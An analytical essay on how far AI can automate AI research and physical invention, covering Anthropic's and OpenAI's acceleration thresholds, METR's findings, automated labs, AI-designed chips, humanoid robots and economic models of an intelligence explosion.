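AI companies have committed in written policies to watch for automated research. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic set a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Cotra, the threshold is met if Anthropic sees or expects to see overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if automated research, rather than more compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

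In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster and was close to doubling its speed, but had not yet done so (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The version of Anthropic's report that METR read in private was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the central estimate in that version as a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

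In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

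The estimate of 1.9 is so close to the threshold that the choice of baseline could determine whether it has been crossed. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Claude was already writing some code. If AI was speeding up progress even then, the baseline is too fast and the true acceleration is greater than 1.9. But Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period, which may have been higher than the average, and using it would make the acceleration smaller. The policy also concerns capabilities overall, whereas METR measured scores on well-specified tasks.

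OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, set different thresholds in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A model reached "High" if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reached "Critical" if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling would be reached before OpenAI's fivefold speed-up.

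Speed is easier to measure than independence, which is a good reason to base a policy on it. But a company can double its speed while people still make every important decision, so crossing Anthropic's threshold would not mean that machines can do AI research unaided. Agents that had only just reached adequacy, in Cotra's sense, might not speed up research.

### Judging what is worth doing

When Anthropic asks a model to make training code run faster, it sets an exact goal and can measure progress by timing the code. A good deal of research, however, consists of finding such a goal for a question that nobody has yet asked. METR looked at this side of research in a second publication of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR gives a model many tasks that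 people have also done, records how long each one takes a person, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A model with a 16-hour horizon is thus expected to fail half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, though it may finish the others in minutes.

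The older tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR chose self-contained tasks whose success a computer could check. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that these tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

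In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The first result is striking because designing evaluations is part of AI research, and METR's staff do it for a living. It would mean more if we knew what share of human designs the same staff would have accepted, since most first drafts in any field are not much use.

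The way models are trained explains at least part of the gap between their coding and their judgement. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. A program can check a proof or run a test in seconds, millions of times over. Judging whether a new research direction was a good choice may take years, and people may still disagree afterwards. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thought that understanding the problem would take much more research.

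The gap may also distort the estimate that Anthropic is moving twice as fast. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and reinforcement learning improves performance most on such tasks. The company could be making twice its former progress on those and much less on everything else. METR is uncertain how closely its benchmark figures track wider ability.

Machines could partly make up for poor judgement by testing many ideas. When a test is quick and needs little computing power, as in small AI experiments, an agent can try a thousand mediocre ideas and keep the one that works. But a full-scale training run may occupy a large part of a company's computers for weeks, so someone has to choose the few ideas to test this way. People currently make that choice, and it gets harder as agents produce more ideas.

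### Which steps of development does this cover?

At the leading companies, machines now do most of the work of designing and building software, and much of the experimenting and finding faults. They can also find improvements on their own where a computer can measure the result. They are weakest at the first step in developing a technology, choosing the problem.

Software also makes several of these steps unusually easy. A machine can start an experiment by itself, because the experiment is a program, and a fault often leaves a record of the line where it occurred. Large-scale production is barely a separate step, because copying a finished program costs almost nothing. Success at AI research is therefore weak evidence that machines could coat foil at tens of metres a minute, or trace a bad batch of batteries to a storeroom door.

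Tacit knowledge is also a smaller obstacle in software, because programmers leave behind code, test results and long written arguments about why a change failed, and models have trained on a vast amount of all three. But even Anthropic's automated research depends on chips, power stations and cooling equipment that people build and repair, and the figures on code and benchmarks don't measure how much of that work a machine could take over.

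## How far can machines invent and build in the physical world?

An AI agent can test a new training method on a computer alone, but testing a new battery also takes physical work, such as weighing powders. Machines now do a good deal of physical work in places designed for them, such as automated laboratories. They do much less in ordinary factories and workshops, and they still need people to handle broken equipment and unfamiliar tasks.

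### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, software proposes a batch of experiments, robots carry them out and measure the results, and the software uses the measurements to choose the next batch. The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products with X-rays. When a recipe failed, the software proposed another. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 of 58 compounds that calculations had predicted would be stable.

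In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The predictions assumed that each element in a crystal occupies its own positions. But in many real crystals two similar elements share positions at random, and the X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can look much alike. The critics thought that at least two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, granted that a person could analyse the data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

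The critics objected mostly to the predictions and the analysis, not to the mixing and heating. A crystallographer would have examined a claim of 41 new compounds in 17 days more closely. A laboratory that runs day and night can produce mistaken results faster than people can check them.

Results are easier to interpret when a machine can measure success directly. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which the model GPT-5 looked for cheaper ways to make a protein outside living cells. The protein was fluorescent, so the brightness of each mixture showed how much protein it had made. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, and Ginkgo's robotic laboratory ran them and returned the results. The best recipe made the protein for 40 per cent less than the previous best method. People chose the goal and still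 had to help handle reagents and improve the procedures. The gain was for one protein, and the same recipe may not suit others.

虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, gives a smaller example from electronics. A system called JARVIS carried out the whole cycle of work on a 60-hertz filter by itself. Its first attempt weakened the signal by 50.6 decibels, to about a 340th of its voltage. The result shows that a machine can get from a design to a measurement, but it is little evidence that a machine can invent, because 60 hertz is the frequency of mains hum in North America and students learn to build filters against it. The survey concludes that people and engineering checks still dominate AI's work on hardware.

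Most laboratories have no robots of this kind. In 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse reported that its AI system Robin had identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin generated the hypotheses, chose the experiments and analysed the data, while people did all the laboratory work. Even a well-equipped automated laboratory can perform only the operations its builders designed it for. Ginkgo's machines move small amounts of liquid between wells in plastic plates, and spreading battery paste on foil would require a different laboratory.

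### AI in chip design

Chip design suits AI better than most engineering does, because much of it is a kind of programming. Engineers describe circuits in a specialised language, and programs check the description and turn it into a layout. An AI model can test its ideas in software until "tape-out", when the designers send the finished layout to a factory.

In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, its first chip for running trained models. Broadcom, an American chip company, turned OpenAI's design into silicon, and Celestica, a manufacturer, helped with the circuit boards and racks. OpenAI's own models worked on the circuits that add and multiply numbers. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists the main figures from OpenAI's November report. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 per cent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI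 estimated that the models' changes had shrunk the logic in the vector units by about 13 per cent and in the matrix units by about 10 per cent, and tests on the manufactured silicon confirmed the improvements.

These are real gains in a working chip, but they apply only to its vector and matrix units, and a chip also needs room for memory and network connections. If those units filled half the chip, the whole chip would shrink by 5 or 6 per cent. People had also decided beforehand what the circuits should compute, so the models were again working towards a goal that a program could measure.

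OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the systems it was compared with. OpenAI attributes this to designing the chip, memory, network and software together for language models. A team could do that without AI, so these figures don't measure AI's contribution. In the report's clearest comparison between AI and people, programs that AI wrote for the chip ran selected parts of one language model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as programs by human experts.

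OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this type. *OpenAI's Jalapeño* (Peddie) puts the start in mid-2024 and the tape-out in November 2025, about 16 months later. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) also dates the start to mid-2024 but counts from when OpenAI began hiring the team, so both durations could be right. Neither duration shows how much time the AI models saved, because no second team designed the same chip without them.

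OpenAI has since worked with the commercial chipmaker AMD, using its models to rewrite important blocks of AMD's leading graphics processor. Engineers had already optimised these blocks heavily, but the models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 per cent. OpenAI says this was about a year's normal progress, made in under five months. The 14 per cent is the best result for a single block, so the processor as a whole would improve by less. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture, which suggests that it trusts them.

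A chip that works in a laboratory also needs more work before it goes into production. In August 2026 OpenAI was still qualifying Jalapeño for production and planned to start using it in data centres by the end of the year, about 13 months after tape-out. OpenAI says the design took nine months. If AI had finished the whole design in an afternoon, the project would have taken about 13 months instead of 22, which is less than twice as fast.

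### General-purpose robots

Factories have used robot arms for decades, but an arm that welds one seam cannot move to another machine and diagnose a fault. Developing technology without people would require robots that can switch between jobs. Many companies are giving such robots a human shape so that they can use stairs, shelves and tools made for people.

Nobody knows exactly how many of these humanoids exist. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites one research firm that counted 19,100 shipped worldwide, another that counted more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance that counted over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese body put China's shipments at more than 40,000, or 97 per cent of the world total.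 The counts may differ partly because these groups define humanoids differently. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree, for example, excludes wheeled machines from its total of about 18,000, according to *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (Gasgoo, 2026).

Growth is very fast by any of these counts. The firm that counted 22,000 found an increase of nearly 300 per cent in a year. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China from 28,000. According to *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026), Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million of its Optimus robots a year, though a line's output can be far below its designed capacity.

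Shipment numbers are also a poor measure of how much work robots do. AgiBot, another Chinese manufacturer, had built 20,000 humanoids by September, and a photograph in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) shows one demonstrating a tea ceremony at a theme park. Many of the Chinese robots in factories are still on trial lines. Black (2026) warns in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* that in videos of robots doing backflips, there is usually a person with a remote control out of sight.

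Some humanoid robots have done regular factory work. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids at a BMW plant in South Carolina had run for about 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal for welding. That is 125 ten-hour shifts, so a human worker would work that many hours in about six months. The robots' forearms failed more often than any other part.

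Agility Robotics, which listed its shares in November 2026, has had to disclose more than most of its competitors. Black reports that Agility has contracts worth $300 million to supply 1,000 of its new Digit robots for three years, or $100,000 per robot per year. The materials for the previous model cost $125,000. Black calls this a mismatch, though each robot would bring in $300,000 over the three years, which would cover materials and leave money for assembly, repairs and research. Agility plans to deliver the new model in the first half of 2027, to customers that include a warehouse operator and a manufacturer of farm machinery. Jobs that suit the robots include feeding materials into a machine and moving items into plastic bins.

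Whether $100,000 a year is expensive depends on how many hours the robot can work. That is $50 an hour if it works 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time human job, and $20 an hour if it works 5,000, which starts to compete with warehouse wages. Charging, breakdowns and waiting for a technician raise the hourly cost. When Digit meets a safety situation that its software cannot interpret, it is meant to put down its load and squat, which is sensible but reduces its working time.

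Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) is an attempt to cover the whole American economy. It estimates that robots of all kinds can perform three-quarters of physical tasks, though mostly in limited settings, and that they compete with people on cost for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. Mass production of humanoids could break this trend, since the past prices are mostly for other kinds of robot.

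Cost matters less for the technology threshold than for employment, because a laboratory might pay far more than a technician's wage for a robot that worked all night. Anthropic's findings about robots' abilities are more relevant. Today's robots can do little general repair, even in highly controlled environments, and repair is similar to the fault-finding that technology development needs. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they couldn't do before. At that rate, they would take more than 30 years to learn half of what remains.

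### Are robots short of brains or bodies?

That slow rate might not last if the main obstacle is software, which has been improving much faster than motors and batteries. In a conversation with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, Cotra grants that the humanoids already in production are not very useful, but leans towards blaming their "brains" more than their bodies. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, one software advance could make tens of thousands of existing robots useful, perhaps within weeks.

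Lee expects robot bodies to delay progress for much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the published version of their conversation, he calls the human hand "miraculous" for its many touch sensors and its range of precise movements. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, though it looks difficult, because it is a matter of physics. Picking something up without crushing it is harder because the robot has to apply exactly the right force.

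The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made a stronger version of the argument about touch. As Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, summarises it, engineers do not yet have sensors that can record the signals people rely on when they use their hands. On this view, the lack of hardware also holds back a robot's software, which cannot learn from data that nobody can collect. Collier also gives the reply that other kinds of sensors may work instead. Cameras do not match the human eye, but self-driving cars supplement them with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot's hand might likewise combine pressure and infrared sensors.

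The reply is plausible for finding an object and judging its shape. It is less convincing for a screw that is starting to cross-thread, because a person feels this as a slight change in resistance at the fingertips and there may be nothing to see. A sensor in the wrist or screwdriver might detect that change, but someone would have to show that it does so reliably.

Lee's other objection is about energy, durability and repair. He imagines a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days, and compares it with a human body that can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not worth buying, however good its software is. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026) reports that The Economist also names reliability, durability and cost as the obstacles to mass use. The headline of The Economist's *Humanoid robots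 are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) is more optimistic, and the magazine suggests that homes may be the first place where the robots are widely used.

Lee is cautious partly because he has been wrong before. Six years before the conversation, he watched Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that went at four miles an hour, deliver lunches at George Mason University in Virginia. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are not everywhere. Lee was not sure exactly why, but suspected a mixture of reliability, maintenance and thin profits. He also recalled that the software of Waymo, the self-driving car company, handled 99 per cent of cases correctly about ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. Even with working technology, Waymo needs years to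 build up its fleet and win approval from regulators.

Waymo's history supports both Cotra and Lee. The cars' hardware was adequate all along, but the software took years to improve, as Cotra says, and deployment was slow even after that, as Lee says. Starship's delivery robots are better evidence for Lee, because they spread slowly even though they needed no great advance in hardware or software. But they mostly show that a useful machine can spread slowly when profits are thin, and a robot that could do a skilled technician's job would earn far more than a delivery robot.

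Remote control can help show whether a robot's software or its hand is limiting it. If a skilled operator can make the robot thread a cable through a bracket, and the robot's own software cannot, the software is the problem. If the operator fails too, the hand is more likely the problem, though the operator may be unable to feel anything through the controls. Cotra suggests asking whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If not, engineers are missing some basic knowledge.

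Better AI can also partly make up for a worse robot body. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. He also expects companies to prefer specialised robots that do most of a job, while a person carries the parts over and makes repairs. That would make business sense, but people would still be doing the physical tasks that are hardest for machines, which are the tasks that keep machines below the technology threshold.

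### Waiting for the experiment

Even perfect robots would have to wait for test results. The sodium battery, for example, must last 15 years in a building at 25°C. Heating it would shorten the test, because many reactions go about twice as fast for every 10°C rise, by a chemist's rule of thumb. At 55°C the battery would age eight times as fast, so 15 years of wear would take a little under two years. At 85°C the rule gives less than three months, but the electrolyte may break down in ways that it never would at room temperature, so the test might not show how long the battery would last in the building.

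A machine with a thousand test chambers could compare a thousand mixtures at once, but each round of tests would still last nearly two years. If each round depends on the results of the last, five rounds take more than nine years. A brilliant designer might need only two rounds, which would take just under four years. Greater intelligence saves time here by making some experiments unnecessary, but the rest still take as long as the chemistry requires.

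Machines can shorten slow physical tests by predicting their results. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (2020), Attia, Grover and colleagues looked for ways to charge a lithium-ion battery in ten minutes without wearing it out early. Their program predicted each battery's life from its first 100 charging cycles and used the predictions to choose what to test next. It found good methods among 224 candidates in 16 days. Testing them all until the batteries wore out would have taken more than 500 days.

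The program could do this because it had learned from similar batteries that researchers had already run until they wore out. A new sodium chemistry would have no such record, and its cells might fail in a way that leaves no trace in the first 100 cycles. A better theory of how batteries age would help, but someone would have to check it against old batteries too. A manufacturer could instead sell the battery after two years of hot tests, but it would then learn about any slower faults from batteries already in customers' buildings.

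## Would machines that match humans go on to surpass them?

People who expect machines to overtake humans usually expect it to start with AI research, because a researcher can finish many small experiments in an afternoon on a computer, while a new battery takes years to test however clever its designer is. They expect machines to improve themselves before improving anything else. I. J. Good made the original argument for such an intelligence explosion in 1965, in about two sentences, and later writers have tried to fill its gaps.

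### Good's argument, step by step

Good's ultraintelligent machine would by definition be a better designer than the people who built it. Good inferred that it could design a machine better than itself, and that each successor could do the same until human intelligence was left far behind.

The machine could improve on itself only if better designs exist. Repeating the process also requires improvements to keep coming at a reasonable rate, an assumption Good did not state. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or the process runs short of something it needs.

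For machines at the technology threshold, the argument fails at an even earlier step. A machine that only matches human designers can build what they can build, which is a machine about as capable as itself. Good gave no reason why it should be able to build a better one.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument on three premises: there will be human-level AI; if there is, AI above the human level will follow; and if that exists, AI far above the human level will follow. He added the condition that nothing, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, gets in the way.

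Chalmers defended the second premise by asking how people would build the first human-level AI. If they used an "extendible" method, one they could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems, they could soon extend it past the human level. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but is not obviously extendible. Language model training has been extendible so far. According to the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in computing power has added about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That gain has stayed roughly constant as computing power grew by many orders of magnitude.

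That line has no feature that marks the human level, though the index covers only what benchmarks test. Machines are already better than most people at mathematics. In October 2026, an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel (2026) uses this example in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* to predict what will happen in AI research.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the one before. The total gain would never reach 22 per cent, however long the process ran. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, likewise calls the returns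 on "cognitive reinvestment" the key issue.

### Copying, speed and better design

Machines could surpass people without becoming more intelligent than them, because programs can be copied and run fast. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper with many signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says that thousands of people now work on frontier AI research and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. The available chips limit the number of copies, and a thousand times as many researchers would not make progress a thousand times as fast. If duplicated work meant that the speed of progress grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, progress would be about 32 times as fast.

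Even that may be an overestimate if the copies share the same blind spots. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of agents working in parallel add as much as many people believe.

Working faster helps more than adding workers when each step of a job depends on the last. Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), estimates that today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed. A machine working at that speed day and night would do as much in a week as a person with a 40-hour week does in almost ten months, though it would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

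Machines gain the advantages of copying and speed as soon as one machine can do one researcher's job. But the technology threshold compares machines collectively with all of humanity, and machines that had only just reached it might already be relying on millions of fast copies. In that case, they would already be using much of their advantage. They could still pull ahead by adding chips, since the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and humanity cannot triple its supply of researchers in a year.

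Better design could make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more research labour, while capability gains shrink the share of research tasks that only humans can do. In this model the tasks depend on one another, so abundant labour on some tasks cannot make up for a shortage on the rest. Capability gains are therefore especially valuable until machines can do every task.

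### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard way to describe how research feeds on itself. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let E be research effort. Software then grows at the rate

A′/A = E^λ · A^(−β)

where A′ is the amount by which A increases per unit of time. The exponent λ shows how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the pace, and less if researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β shows how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the return to research.

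While people do the research, E grows only when companies hire. Once AI does it, better software also produces more research labour from the same chips, so E rises in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 1. With r = 1.4, β is about 0.71 and each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7, β is about 1.43 and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before.

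| Doubling of A | Months if r = 1.4 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| Second | 9.8 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Third | 8.1 | 12 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 6.6 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 5.4 | 12 | 39.4 |
| All five | 42 | 60 | 119 |

Software becomes 32 times as good in every column, but this takes three and a half years in one column and almost ten in another. If the doublings in the r = 1.4 column continued forever, they would take a total of 12/(1 − 0.82) months, or about 67 using the unrounded ratio, so according to the equation software would become infinitely good before the end of the sixth year.

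The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ. If r is 1.4 and λ is 0.5 instead of 1, each doubling takes only about 9 per cent less time than the one before, and the whole series takes 127 months. A forecaster who knew r exactly but not λ could therefore be wrong about the timing by years.

Nobody expects the infinite series of doublings to be completed. The thirtieth doubling would take little more than a day, but a full-scale training run takes weeks. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues more generally that progress can be extremely fast but not infinite if there is a minimum "generation time", the time needed to go once round the loop. Only a finite number of rounds can then happen before a given date, and each adds a finite amount. Software may also approach a ceiling set by the chips, the training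 data or the limits of intelligence.

Forethought describes a more likely course, in which progress speeds up as machines take over the work, settles at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time stops shrinking, and levels off near a ceiling. That could still be dangerous. If machines made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

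The A in this model also measures efficiency more than intelligence. If A rises a thousandfold, the same chips can do a thousand times as much work of a kind AI can already do. That may not help with work that AI does badly however much computing power it uses, such as tasks whose answers nobody can reliably mark.

### How large are the returns to research?

If software has been improving at a steady rate, the two exponents must have been in balance, with extra effort just offsetting the growing difficulty of ideas. Then r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, meaning AI companies need a third as much computing power to reach a given level of capability. They reckon that research effort has also roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of 1, the border between speeding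 up and slowing down.

Small changes to the inputs move r well away from 1. Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency include 2.5-fold and tenfold. If effort triples, these make r about 0.8 and 2.1. The figures for effort are at least as uncertain, because they rely on total staff numbers, which include people who do no research, and on computing power for experiments. Hardly any data exist on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems that do research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort is probably growing faster than it used to, and estimates of r that ignore this are too high.

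Other researchers have read the evidence differently. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found in November 2026 that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress cost more research spending than the last. They thought ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. That alone cannot rule out an explosion, because ideas also get harder to find in the r = 1.4 example. It would prevent one only if the difficulty grew faster than extra research effort could offset.

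Better data would narrow the range of estimates for r, but might not settle whether an explosion would happen. If r is close to 1, either outcome is possible, and r may change as software improves. Forethought argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens afterwards.

### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

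If AI multiplies the amount of thinking while computing power stays fixed, ideas may come faster than they can be tested. The outcome depends on how well one input can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input sets a limit. For example, if σ is 0.5 and thinking and computing start with equal weight, even unlimited thinking would only double research effort.

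In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what each case implies. If σ is above 1, an explosion needs only an r above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1 and thinking and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumed in calculating the speed-up at Anthropic, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

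To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this alone, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that thinking could easily replace computing. But models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power than before. When they counted experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power, their estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would be worthless without extra experiments.

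The study therefore supports both answers. It has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and it assumes that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. A wrong ratio would not distort the results if it stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

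Much of the dispute is over whether small experiments can replace large ones. A company with enough computing power for one full-sized experiment could instead run a thousand at a thousandth of the size. If machines learned to predict full-sized results from these better than people can, they would learn more from the same chips. If σ is low, Forethought's conclusion that feedback could overcome diminishing returns depends on something like this.

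Past progress gives only limited support for relying on these small experiments. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that efficiency in the first stage of training rose 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Many improvements have thus helped mainly at a large scale, where tests are most expensive. This may be because developers expected a growing supply of chips and looked for methods to suit it. Machines with a fixed supply would look for different methods, and nobody knows how many they would find.

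### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist known for early forecasts of the boom in solar power and batteries, expects very fast progress but no intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next.

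Smith lists four arguments for this view. In OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of research. Each gain in ability produces a smaller speed-up than the last. Faster progress would require exponentially more chips and money. Finally, AI progress had shown no sign of accelerating.

Recent evidence has weakened the last argument most. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and Garicano and Imas also found an acceleration. But companies have also been giving their AI researchers more computing power, so this doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself. It may be the kind of loop Naam describes, which speeds up only while someone keeps adding chips.

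His point about short pieces of research is also getting weaker. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. The arguments about diminishing returns and resources are stronger, but they depend on the values of r and σ, which remain uncertain.

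Naam's figure of five to ten draws on a model from the Elasticity Institute, but a paper by Cunningham and colleagues at the same institute puts the shortfall lower. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to produce that gain. Anthropic's staff estimated in spring 2026 that Claude had made them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of 9 per cent for each of the 16 points added since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point would need to be nearly twice as large for the loop to sustain itself.

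The fourfold figure comes from a survey and is very likely too high. With the rest of that calculation unchanged, the loop would be as weak as Naam believes if AI had raised research productivity by only about 30 to 60 per cent over those 16 points. An increase that small is possible for early 2026, but hard to reconcile with what METR found in the autumn.

The best reply to Naam is that an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. In early 2025 AI was barely useful to researchers, so most of the gain probably came late. If productivity did quadruple, and the second doubling came in the last four points, productivity rose by 19 per cent a point over those four, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't have measurements that detailed, but they think the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

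Patel has a different reason to expect the loop to strengthen. He argues in his November essay that AI research suits machines even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, which current AI rarely supplies. AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why, and a machine can find those by combining known ideas and testing them with great persistence.

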